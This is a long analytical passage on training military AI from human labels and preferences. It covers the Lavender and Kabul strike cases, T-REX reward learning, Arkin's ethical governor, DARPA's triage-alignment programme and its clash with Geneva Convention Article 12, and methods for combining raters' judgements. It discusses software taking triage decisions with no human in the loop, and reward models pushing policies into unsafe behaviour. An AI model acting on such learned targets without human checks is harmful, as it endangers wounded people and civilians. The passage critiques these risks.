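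The officers also described a check of several hundred marked people, which found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and the check could not have caught a bad definition of an operative. A checker who shared the team's loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly marked.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to check the training data, so the dispute remains unresolved. Even on +972's account, officers ordered the strikes, and Lavender was neither a weapon nor an autonomous system in the sense used here. +972's report illustrates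 how a definition can go wrong, but not how a weapon trained on such labels would behave.

### When a whole unit makes the same mistake

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The strike team found one and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

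Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official inquiry and presented its findings that November. He found no violation of the law, and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns. The team had taken ordinary events in Ahmadi's day as signs of an attack. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child would have been easy to miss.

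Several people watched that video, but they started from the same warning, so their agreement added little. A calculation shows how misleading such agreement can be. Suppose two teams of three analysts label clips as armed or harmless, and each analyst is wrong on 20% of them. On the first team, the analysts' errors are independent. On the second, a misleading briefing makes all three wrong on 15% of clips, and each errs independently on about 6% of the rest.

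| | Independent errors | Shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Each analyst's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Clips on which all three agree | 52% | 86% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 17% |

An engineer who measured only agreement would choose the team with the shared briefing, and averaging that team's answers would not remove the error its members share.

For 19 days, the military publicly maintained that the Kabul strike had stopped an imminent attack. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had interviewed Ahmadi's family and colleagues and pieced together his day. If engineers had added the clip to a training set in the first week, they would probably have labelled it a correct identification. Few strikes get that kind of outside scrutiny. People, rather than a trained policy, chose the target in Kabul, so the inquiry is evidence about how labels go wrong but not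 about how a trained weapon behaves.

To counter confirmation bias before a strike, Said recommended procedures that include having people challenge the team's assumptions. Developers could do something similar when labelling footage by giving some clips to annotators who have not seen the intelligence. If those annotators see a family car where the first team saw a bomber's car, developers should find out why before using the label in training.

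### When the machine suggests the label

Annotators increasingly start from a computer's suggestions. Ukraine's detection software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and helps people identify targets. UNITED24 Media reports that dozens of AI and computer-vision systems are in use at the front for tasks such as analysing intelligence and finding camouflaged troops. The ministry does not say whether people's responses to these systems become new labels. If they do, new models will learn partly from earlier models' mistakes.

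Suppose software marks 70 of the 100 tanks in some footage, and an annotator confirms those 70 and adds 10 more. The other 20 stay in the training set labelled as background, so the next model is trained to miss them. Measured against the new labels, the old software found 70 of 80 tanks, or 87.5%, although it found only 70% of the tanks in the footage. Any claim that a system finds 70% of targets likewise depends on someone's count of the targets.

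An approval may also involve very little judgement. The officers quoted by +972 said that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine targets independently. A log containing only a name and the word "approved" would look the same in both cases, so an engineer who later used it as a human label might mistake a cursory approval for an independent judgement.

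Developers can prevent some of this by recording whether the annotator saw a suggestion first and how long the decision took. They can also have people label a sample of the footage from scratch, although this takes time that the suggestions were meant to save. The difference between those labels and the approved ones shows how much the machine's suggestions influenced the annotators.

### Can a learner surpass its teachers?

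A system can still become better than the people it learned from. The bowling programs that Warnell and colleagues studied overtook most of their trainers, who could recognise a good result without being able to produce one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for systems to outperform the poor demonstrations they learn from.

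Behaviour cloning cannot distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones. T-REX, a method from Brown and colleagues, uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It takes short clips from two demonstrations and trains a reward model to give the clip from the better-ranked one a higher total reward, using the same kind of loss as for preference comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The demonstrations need only contain observations, so the method could work with footage that lacks the pilots' control inputs.

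With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, often by a wide margin, and fell short only in *Hero*. It also did well with simulated walking and hopping robots, and still worked when about 15% of the pairs in the ranking were in the wrong order. But the demonstrators were mostly half-trained programs, and in the main experiments the ranking came from the true score, which an army doesn't have for most of its decisions.

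T-REX works by continuing a trend. Suppose a drone kept a truck in view for 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on three recorded patrols, ranked from worst to best. A reward model can fit this ranking by rewarding time in view, and training will then push the policy towards 100%, which none of the operators achieved. Now suppose the patrols were flown at 120, 100 and 80 metres, and the lower ones ranked higher because the picture was clearer. A model that rewards low flight fits this ranking equally well, but the ranking doesn't show at what height flying lower stops being better, so the policy may descend to ten metres, where the driver can shoot the drone down.

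A learner can outperform the operator who taught it if its reward model is accurate enough. Suppose the model's total for any policy is within δ of the true value. The policy that scores best under the model is then at most 2δ worse than the best possible policy, because the model may overrate the first by δ and underrate the second by δ. A learner that follows this policy is therefore certain to beat an operator who falls more than 2δ short of the best. If a perfect patrol scores 100 and δ is 10, the learner will score at least 80, which beats an operator who averages 70 but may not beat one who averages 90. The error must also stay within δ for behaviour that nobody demonstrated, where the model is least reliable.

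In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum dropped the human ranking. They copied the demonstrator by behaviour cloning, added increasing amounts of random behaviour to the copy, and assumed that the noisier versions were worse. That assumption is reasonable for flying, because random joystick movements rarely help, but it fails if the demonstrator has a consistent blind spot. A copy of an operator who ignores every ambulance would report an armed one only when it was acting at random, and the method would rank that run lower.

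Human rankings keep a system from inheriting a mistake only if the people doing the ranking can see the mistake. In the days after the Kabul strike, the unit that carried it out would probably have ranked it among its successes. A system needs information from another source to correct a mistaken belief shared by everyone who trains it.

### Arkin's case against copying soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks soldiers' conduct is the wrong standard. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin also argues that fear and anger cloud soldiers' judgement, and that people under stress tend to interpret new information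 to fit what they expect. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, and can hold its fire when a soldier might shoot in self-defence.

Arkin would therefore have engineers write the limits on force by hand instead of learning them from soldiers' behaviour. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against rules from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks them. Another component can make the system more restrained, but never less, after an attack causes more harm than expected. Arkin expects autonomous systems eventually to do better than soldiers in narrow situations, and has supported a moratorium on their use until researchers can show that they do.

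For this to work, engineers must be able to write the law as rules, and the machine must be able to recognise the facts to which the rules apply. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, has argued that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that the law has no definition of a civilian that anyone could turn into code. Recognition has improved much since then, as the Ukrainian software shows for vehicles. Sharkey's point about definitions still holds, because a person's status can depend on what they are doing and why, which a camera may not show.

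Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made a different objection, that emotions can also restrain soldiers and that a machine without compassion might kill where a person would have refused. This is a fair criticism of Arkin's governor, but a system trained on footage of mostly completed attacks would not learn compassion either.

The survey supports a narrower conclusion than Arkin's. Most of the troops did not report mistreating anyone, and an annotator replaying a video in an office is not afraid of being shot. The figures are a good reason not to train on everything soldiers do, but they don't rule out learning from judgements that someone has checked against the law.

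Hand-written limits also depend on someone's judgement. A governor that applies the rule of proportionality needs a figure for acceptable civilian deaths, and the officers Statman and colleagues questioned could not agree on one. An engineer who sets that figure at 50 makes the same kind of choice as a rater, but there is less evidence of where the choice came from.

The governor also depends on recognition software to identify objects, and engineers train that software on people's labels. The governor can enforce a rule against attacking ambulances only if the annotators labelled ambulances correctly.

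## Can a system be matched to one decision-maker?

An engineer who writes a limit on civilian deaths into a machine imposes that limit on everyone who uses it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has instead spent more than three years testing software adjusted to suit an individual, in a programme called In the Moment. The software, which is not a weapon, triages battlefield casualties. A medic answers questions about imaginary patients, and the software then tries to make the choices she would have made. The published experiments used only simulated patients.

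### Why measure the decision-maker?

DARPA announced the programme in March 2022, and research teams began work in June 2023, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The agency's first concern was how to test software when there is no agreed right answer. Engineers normally score software against ground truth. DARPA explained that this can work for a self-driving car because the rules of the road stay the same and engineers can build fixed values for risk into its training. But in combat, a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next, and experienced officers disagree.

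DARPA took its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, and there may be no way to tell whose line is right. Researchers therefore check whether a program's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment applies the same test to triage decisions. A program can pass by sharing the experts' mistakes, but the test doesn't require a known correct answer.

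DARPA's In the Moment programme measures the tendencies that lead competent people to decide differently, which it calls key decision-maker attributes. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) gives tolerance for risk and readiness to follow rules as examples. Turek, who managed the programme at its launch, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. The programme looks at whether the software shares the person's attributes, whereas AI researchers often expect trust to depend on technical performance, such as a low error rate.

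Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote DARPA as seeking software that could eventually go beyond advice and take over decisions such as combat triage, with no human in the loop. They see an urgent need for it where a decision must be made within seconds and there is no time to wait for a human. Medics have more reason to care about the software's priorities when they won't be there to correct its decisions.

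### From answers to a profile

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* how one of the teams measured people. The researchers wrote short scenarios about a combat medic containing questions, or probes, that each force a hard choice. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action.

Most of their work concerned two attributes. "Volume of life" is the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high may treat several moderately wounded patients before one close to death, while one who scores low treats the most severely wounded first, even if fewer people survive. "Quality of life" is the weight a medic gives to how well survivors will function.

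Each answer receives a score on the attribute, but an average of the scores doesn't show how the person's choices vary. Suppose a medic picks the highest-scoring option half the time and the lowest-scoring option the other half, and a program always picks the one in the middle. Both average 0.5, yet they never make the same choice. Cohn and colleagues therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how often the person makes each kind of choice.

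The researchers estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They asked fewer, and filled the gaps with kernel density estimation. This technique places a small, smooth bump over each recorded score, adds up the bumps, and scales the result so that the total probability is 1. If a medic's answers scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the curve also gives some probability to 0.75. The researchers have to choose the width of the bumps, which matters most when there are few answers.

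The next step is to compare the medic's distribution, P, with the distribution of the software's choices, Q. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Each sum runs over all the kinds of choice. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, as with the medic and the program that both averaged 0.5. In a less extreme case, the choices might divide like this:

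| | Low-scoring options | Middling options | High-scoring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic (P) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Software (Q) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Average of the two (M) | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The first sum is 0.117 and the second is 0.132, so the divergence is 0.12. Some of this divergence may be due to chance. If the same medic answered two different sets of 12 probes, her two profiles would diverge by about 0.06 on average before any smoothing, which is half the divergence in the table. With 40 probes in each set, the average would fall to about 0.02.

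### How does the software choose?

Kitware, an American software company, built one of the programme's decision-makers from large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Its first version described the attribute in the model's instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) told a model what fairness means, for example, and how a person with high or low fairness behaves, then asked it to choose. Because a model's answers vary, they collected five answers under the desired instruction and five under its opposite. Each of the first five counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each of the others as a vote against.

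The test used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including protocol focus, risk aversion and utilitarianism. The target was a high or low level of an attribute. Without instructions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chose the option that fitted the target about half the time. With instructions and voting, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. Another model, Falcon, stayed below 50%. The people who wrote the scenarios also labelled the options, and they made the labels obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. The test therefore shows that a model can follow a definition, but not that it can imitate a particular medic.

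Kitware's later method, which Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, no longer lets the language model choose. For each attribute, the model reads the situation, the options, a definition and five scored examples from similar situations. It writes a short reason and gives every option a score from 0 to 1. A simple calculation then finds the option whose scores (s) are nearest to the person's target values (t):

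distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Suppose a medic must choose which of two injured soldiers to help first. One is from her own unit and has a broken leg. The other is from a different unit, has a chest wound, and caused the explosion by handling a grenade carelessly. The two attributes are affiliation focus (how far she favours her own unit) and merit focus (how far she favours patients who are not to blame for what happened).

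| | Affiliation focus | Merit focus | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the broken leg first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Treat the chest wound first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Medic A's target | 0.8 | 0.6 | | |
| Medic B's target | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |

For Medic A, the distance to the first option is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, so the software treats the broken leg first, whereas for Medic B it treats the chest wound first. The formula has no term for how badly either man is hurt. Unless engineers make medical urgency one of the attributes, the wounds can affect the choice only through the language model's scores for affiliation and merit.

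Using the distance formula to make the choice lets engineers inspect and store the scores, and switch to another medic's target without running the model again. Adams and colleagues also found that language models tend to favour options that rate highly on every moral attribute, which makes the models hard to match to someone with low scores. The formula reduced this problem.

Tests of the method used two general collections, one of chatbot replies to moral questions and one of chatbot answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Across all possible targets, two small models picked the right option 55% to 56% of the time, when guessing would give roughly 50%. The best result, 68%, came from a much larger model on the helpfulness collection, using a sample of the targets. For triage, Kitware (2025) reports that the method improved the average alignment score by 31% over an unmatched model.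 But that score is based on the gap between the program's average attribute value and the target, so a program that swung between extremes could score perfectly if they averaged out to the target.

Matching takes much less of the operator's time than behaviour cloning, because setting a target requires only a few dozen answers and no retraining. But the software can reproduce only differences between people that somebody has already named as attributes. If a medic always treats the quietest patient first because she has learned that silence is a bad sign, nothing in her profile would represent that habit.

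### From 10 participants to three studies

Cohn and colleagues report three studies over 12 months. The first tested whether decision-makers differ in a measurable way. Ten people, a mix of medical professionals and laypeople, worked through three stories about casualties at the point of injury. Experts then scored their answers for willingness to deny or withdraw care, concern for quality of life, and concern for the mission.

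The answers formed clusters, which Cohn and colleagues take as evidence of distinct styles of decision-making. But the study collected 28 responses in total, fewer than the researchers now think they need for one person's profile in one scenario. They also report no repeat test to show whether the styles last, which matters because they define the attributes as stable traits. They accept that a medic who values saving the most lives may switch to treating the critical patients once enough others are safe, without her underlying attribute changing. That is reasonable, but it also makes it easy to explain away inconsistent answers.

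The researchers then ran a small internal test of how to represent the person the software should match. When they used a single number as the target, alignment scores clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for software they had designed to match. Using distributions instead spread the scores out, so the team adopted them.

The second study was the first to test whether alignment predicts trust. Its 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They answered probes in text and in virtual reality, then reviewed decisions by anonymous decision-makers, without knowing which were software. After each set, they rated how much they trusted the decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate to it. Some of the software was based on a language model, and another type searched a library of earlier triage decisions for cases with similar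 injuries and a similar attribute profile.

Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of probes, about 12 per attribute, and partly to software that had learned from too narrow a range of behaviour. Participants also often found the scenarios too unclear for them to apply their usual approach with confidence.

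In the third study, the researchers cut each scenario to six probes, added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries, and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. They also tried a new way of estimating distributions from few answers. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the study cannot show which of them helped.

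The team then replaced the fixed scores that experts had given every answer. The new method has a larger group of people answer both simple trade-off questions and realistic ones, then uses their answers to estimate how likely people with a given attribute value are to pick each option. For example, perhaps 80% of people whose priority is saving the most lives would treat two moderately wounded patients before a critical one, compared with 30% of everyone else. Each time a medic made that choice, the odds that she belonged to the first group would rise by a factor of 2.7.

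When the researchers rescored the third study in this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new scoring makes sense because it relies on what people do rather than on an expert's opinion of what an answer means. However, the researchers developed it after seeing the original scoring fail for quality of life, and they tested it on the same data. They need to test it on new participants to show that it doesn't just fit chance patterns in one dataset.

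Smith and colleagues ran a separate pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Each person saw AI triage decisions that either agreed or disagreed with their own. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). Some participants received explanations of the AI's recommendations, and these had the greatest effect when the AI agreed with the person.

### The evaluation with military medics

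The programme's strongest evidence comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, de Visser and other researchers, including the programme's evaluation team. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and report results for 64. The presentation is undated, but the evaluation probably took place after April 2025. The programme's second phase began that month, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and matching several attributes at once was one of that phase's goals.

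The evaluation measured affiliation focus, merit focus, personal safety, and search or stay. Personal safety is the priority people give to their own safety when triage becomes dangerous. Search or stay is their tendency to look for more casualties instead of continuing with the patients they have. For each participant, the researchers selected the software targets that matched them most and least closely. The participant then rated their trust in the decisions of the matched software, the mismatched software and a baseline with no target.

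The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the software was matched on one attribute and .23 when it was matched on several, both statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that about 5% of the variation in trust is associated with alignment in each case. The rest comes from other factors, including some participants' habit of rating every decision-maker generously. Choosing the closest and most distant targets also gave the experiment a wide range of alignment, which tends to raise a correlation. Among several programs that all matched a medic fairly well, alignment would probably predict trust even less well.

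When participants had to choose between the matched software and the baseline, they chose the matched software 85% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlations because a forced choice removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. A medic who slightly prefers the matched software every time will choose it every time, even though her trust ratings for the two hardly differ.

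A forced choice also has no option for "neither". Kitware says the second phase aimed to raise preference for matched software over the baseline from 60% to 85%, and the evaluation reached 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be much harder to achieve, because a medic can prefer one program to another and still want to treat the patients herself. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional as a control, and a choice between that person and the matched software would better measure willingness to delegate.

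McVay and colleagues also report that participants' answers predicted what they did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order they treated patients in and whom they evacuated. This supports the claim that the questions measure more than a style of answering questionnaires, but not that whatever they measure is stable over time.

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes later trials of the method at bases in Colchester and Oxfordshire in October 2025. Medics answered questions at a desk and then worked in virtual reality. Next, they reviewed decisions attributed to a lead medic but actually made by an AI that either shared their attributes or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to it. The article explains the design but gives no results.

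Kitware's January 2026 account of the second phase also describes plans but gives no performance results. DARPA originally intended this phase to cover mass-casualty events, and Kitware now describes an extension to cyber security, where decisions trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A defender might shut down an infected server to keep its data confidential, or leave it running because a hospital depends on it. Kitware is testing software agents in simulated networks and has added a step that predicts which attributes matter in each situation. If the second phase lasts the 18 months that DARPA first planned, it will end in October 2026.

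The current web page for DARPA's *In the Moment* describes the whole programme as aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans. Kitware's published tests used much more modest models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The company chose small ones partly because they run on a single graphics processor.

### Is trusted software right?

The civilians in Smith and colleagues' study had no training to judge whether a triage decision was medically sound, but they trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. Their trust evidently depended on agreement rather than medical quality, and medics may respond the same way on questions they find difficult. If so, a medic who consistently underestimates internal bleeding would be inclined to trust software that does the same.

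Explanations may not protect her either, since in the pilot they mainly strengthened existing trust. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, a study outside DARPA's programme, gives a more worrying example. Triage experts answered a questionnaire about their values, and a software agent used their answers to decide which patients it would handle. All the experts trusted the agent's decisions about its patients. Two left patients with the agent without reading its explanations, because reading took too long.

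The medic's trust can be misplaced because many triage decisions contain questions of fact, such as whether a patient will survive an hour without surgery. Cohn and colleagues added injury scores to their third study because participants needed such facts to apply their values. DARPA could answer that the programme deals with decisions that have no right answer, which is fair when two options are equally sound medically and differ only in values.

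*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Suppose one triage program shares a medic's values exactly but misjudges the wounds in 20% of cases. Another misjudges only 5%, but its values differ slightly from hers and would lead it to a different choice in 5% of cases. If the two kinds of problem are independent, the first program does what the medic would choose if she knew all the facts 80% of the time, and the second does so about 90% of the time. She should prefer the second by her own standards, even though a questionnaire about values would match her to the first.

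Researchers could test this without risking patients by running each program's decisions through a physiology simulator, like the one Kitware already uses to generate casualties with realistic injuries and vital signs. They could then report how many simulated patients die under each program and how many medics would delegate to it. It would be useful to find that medics prefer a matched program that saves as many patients as the baseline, but concerning if the program they prefer loses more.

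### Attributes and the law on treating the wounded

Some of the attributes also conflict with a legal rule. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including the enemy's. Under it, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one patient before another. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, also covers wounded civilians and forbids distinctions between patients on any grounds other than medical ones.

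| Attribute | What a high score favours | Comparison with Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | Patients from the medic's own unit | Conflicts if it decides who goes first |
| Merit focus | Patients who are not to blame for the situation | Conflicts if it decides who goes first |
| Quality of life | Patients likely to function well afterwards | Doubtful, especially if the aim is a return to duty |
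| Volume of life | The greatest number of survivors | Probably compatible, as the chance of survival is a medical matter |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties | Compatible if the aim is to find more urgent cases |
| Personal safety | The medic's own protection | Mostly a separate question, about the risks a medic must take |

*ALIGN (2025)*, a Kitware-related demonstration of this kind of software, includes a scenario in which one of the injured people is a thief with the more serious wounds. The baseline model treats the thief first because of those wounds. Software matched to someone with high moral desert should do the opposite, since Hu and colleagues define this attribute, an earlier one much like merit focus, as favouring patients with more moral merit. If the thief were a soldier, the baseline would follow Article 12 and the matched software would break it.

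Matching can therefore make software more popular with its user but less lawful. How often this would happen depends on how many medics favour their own unit or disfavour people they blame. A close match to a medic with neither tendency would do no harm.

The British trial included questions about affiliation only where the injuries were comparable. Article 12 is harder to apply in those cases, because the medic has to start with someone and medical need doesn't determine whom to treat first. Even so, she could go to the nearest patient or choose at random. On a strict reading, Article 12 rules out using a patient's unit to decide.

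The programme has serious reasons for measuring such attributes. Hu and colleagues selected theirs from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, because they influence real decisions and people's trust in those decisions. A medic who favours her own unit will do so whether or not anyone measures it, and her commander would be better off knowing. Measurement could also support the law if instructors used the results to correct her. The programme also has advisers on ethical, legal and societal questions (DARPA, 2024). However, measuring a tendency towards favouritism is different from building software that acts on it.

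Cohn and colleagues warn that matching a system to one person may amplify that person's biases. For example, a system matched to a medic who puts great weight on quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want medical doctrine and ethical standards to limit how far software can adapt to its user.

Setting everybody's affiliation target to zero would not be enough, because the software would then choose the option with the lowest affiliation score. That might mean treating the soldier from another unit first even when the medic's own comrade was closer to death. A language model could avoid this by giving a low affiliation score to any choice with a good medical reason, but the engineers would be relying on it to do so every time.

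A safer design would first check the options for medical urgency and remove any that Article 12 forbids. The distance formula would then choose among the rest. In the case of the two soldiers, the check would leave only treating the chest wound first, so the software would make the same choice for Medic A and Medic B.

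## How can conflicting judgements be combined?

Matching software to one medic settles disagreement by excluding everyone else's judgements. The checkpoint drone has many operators but one policy, so engineers need a rule for combining several judgements of the same clip into one training signal. Researchers call this aggregation. The right rule depends on why the operators disagree. Voting can cancel out their mistakes, but if they want different things, it only decides whose preferences are overridden. The experiments on such rules mostly used simulated robots and chatbots, and none trained a weapon.

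### When does a majority beat its members?

Suppose five operators judge whether a truck is armed. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

The improvement from 80% to 94% depends on the operators making their errors independently. If a misleading briefing makes all five misjudge the same clips, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single operator.

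A majority can also do worse than its best member. If one operator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, all three are right on 32.4% of clips. The best operator and one of the others are right on another 43.2%, and the two weaker operators correctly outvote the best one on 3.6%. The majority is therefore right on about 79% of clips, so the engineers would have done better to ask the best operator alone, if they had known who that was.

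### Giving better raters more weight

The best weight for each operator's answer depends on how much that answer should change the odds that the truck is armed. An operator who is right 90% of the time, whether or not a truck is armed, answers "armed" nine times as often for armed trucks as for harmless ones, so her "armed" multiplies the odds by 9. The same answer from an operator who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. If the stronger operator answers "armed" and two operators who are each right 60% of the time answer "harmless", the odds that the truck is armed still rise by a factor of 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4.

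Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which an operator who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

This gives the best operator a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so outvoting her would take six of them. Someone who guesses at random gets no weight.

Most operators don't err equally in both directions. The sergeant from the earlier example reports 90% of armed trucks and 40% of harmless ones, so her report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. When she moves on, she divides them by 6. The corporal reports 60% and 10%, so his report multiplies the odds by 6, and when he moves on he divides them by 2.25. If their mistakes are independent and one truck in ten is armed, their answers combine like this:

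| Sergeant | Corporal | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the truck is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Report | 13.5 | 60% |
| Report | Move on | 1 | 10% |
| Move on | Report | 1 | 10% |
| Move on | Move on | 0.07 | 0.8% |

When the two disagree, their answers cancel exactly. The calculation produces a probability rather than a decision, so a commander can still set the reporting threshold.

The US Army's 2024 research agenda also calls for software to weight feedback by expertise. However, McGwire's study of satellite-image analysts suggests that rank and qualifications are a poor substitute for measured error rates.

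### Estimating reliability without ground truth

Engineers can measure an operator's reliability on trucks that a patrol later searched. If too few were searched, they can estimate it from how often operators agree with each other. The three operators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. If half the trucks are armed and each operator is as likely to misjudge an armed truck as an unarmed one, the best operator will agree with each of the others on 58% of clips (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the other two will agree with each other on 52%.

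An engineer who sees only those agreement rates can work backwards. For each pair, let *c* be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If mistakes are independent, *c* is the product of the two operators' skills, where skill is *a* = 2*p* − 1. The best operator's skill therefore satisfies

a₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃ = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

so a₁ is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. Nobody has looked under a tarpaulin.

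The equation has another solution, −0.8. Three operators who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would agree at the same rates, so the engineer has to assume that most operators do better than guessing. The method also needs many clips. With 600, the standard error of an agreement rate is about two percentage points, as large as the gap between 52% and 50% that the answer depends on.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extended this reasoning to any number of raters. Their Spectral Meta-Learner starts from a table of the covariances between every pair of raters, which measure how far two raters' answers rise and fall together. It then finds the table's leading eigenvector, the set of weights whose products best reproduce the table. The combined answer is

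sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …)

where f is +1 if a rater answers "armed" and −1 if not, and v is the rater's weight. Each weight is proportional to 2*p* − 1, with *p* now averaged over armed and harmless trucks. This approximates the logarithmic weights well for raters who are only a little better than chance, but it gives too little to an outstanding one. Five 60% operators could now outvote the best operator, instead of six.

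An older method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, makes its estimates in rounds. Parisi and colleagues explain that it usually starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and working out each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable answers, uses the new answers to recalculate the rates, and repeats this until the figures settle. A bad starting guess can lead to a poor solution, and Parisi and colleagues found it safer to start from their own method's answers than from the majority's.

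*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to people who compare chatbot replies. For each possible true preference, the method estimates how often each rater would choose the first reply, the second or a tie. It can therefore distinguish a rater who avoids choosing between replies from one who clicks carelessly.

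Raters who share a mistake can make these methods fail. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel" of raters whose answers follow something other than the truth. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the Spectral Meta-Learner ignores the cartel as long as the honest raters have the larger sum of squared skills. Ten operators who are right 70% of the time each have a skill of 0.4, so their sum is 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. If three others follow an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of the tarpaulin, 95% of the time, their sum is 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, and the condition is not met.

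Given enough clips, the method would put all its weight on the three operators. If half the trucks were armed, its labels would be right only half the time, whereas a simple majority of all 13 operators would be right about 83% of the time. Operators who took the same course could easily share such a habit without colluding. Searching 50 trucks would be enough to reveal a failure that large.

### Crowd-PrefRL

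*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, used the Spectral Meta-Learner to train simulated robots. Every member of a crowd compares the same pairs of clips, and the method merges their choices into one label per pair. The labels are used to train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, and the crowd compares new clips in each round.

The crowds were also software, and each simulated rater applied the task's own reward function imperfectly. Some were barely sensitive to differences between clips, some put more weight on a clip's last moments, and some accidentally chose the wrong clip up to 20% of the time. Most chose wrongly in 15% to 40% of comparisons, close to the 12% to 37% that Brown and colleagues had measured in people.

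The researchers generated 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 raters) and had them judge clips of a walking robot. The Spectral Meta-Learner made fewer labelling mistakes than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, whatever the crowd's size, and it was larger when some members were much more accurate than others. This fits the theory, because the method gives equally skilled raters equal weights, which makes it a majority vote. The method's labels were also better than the best individual's in nearly all the crowds.

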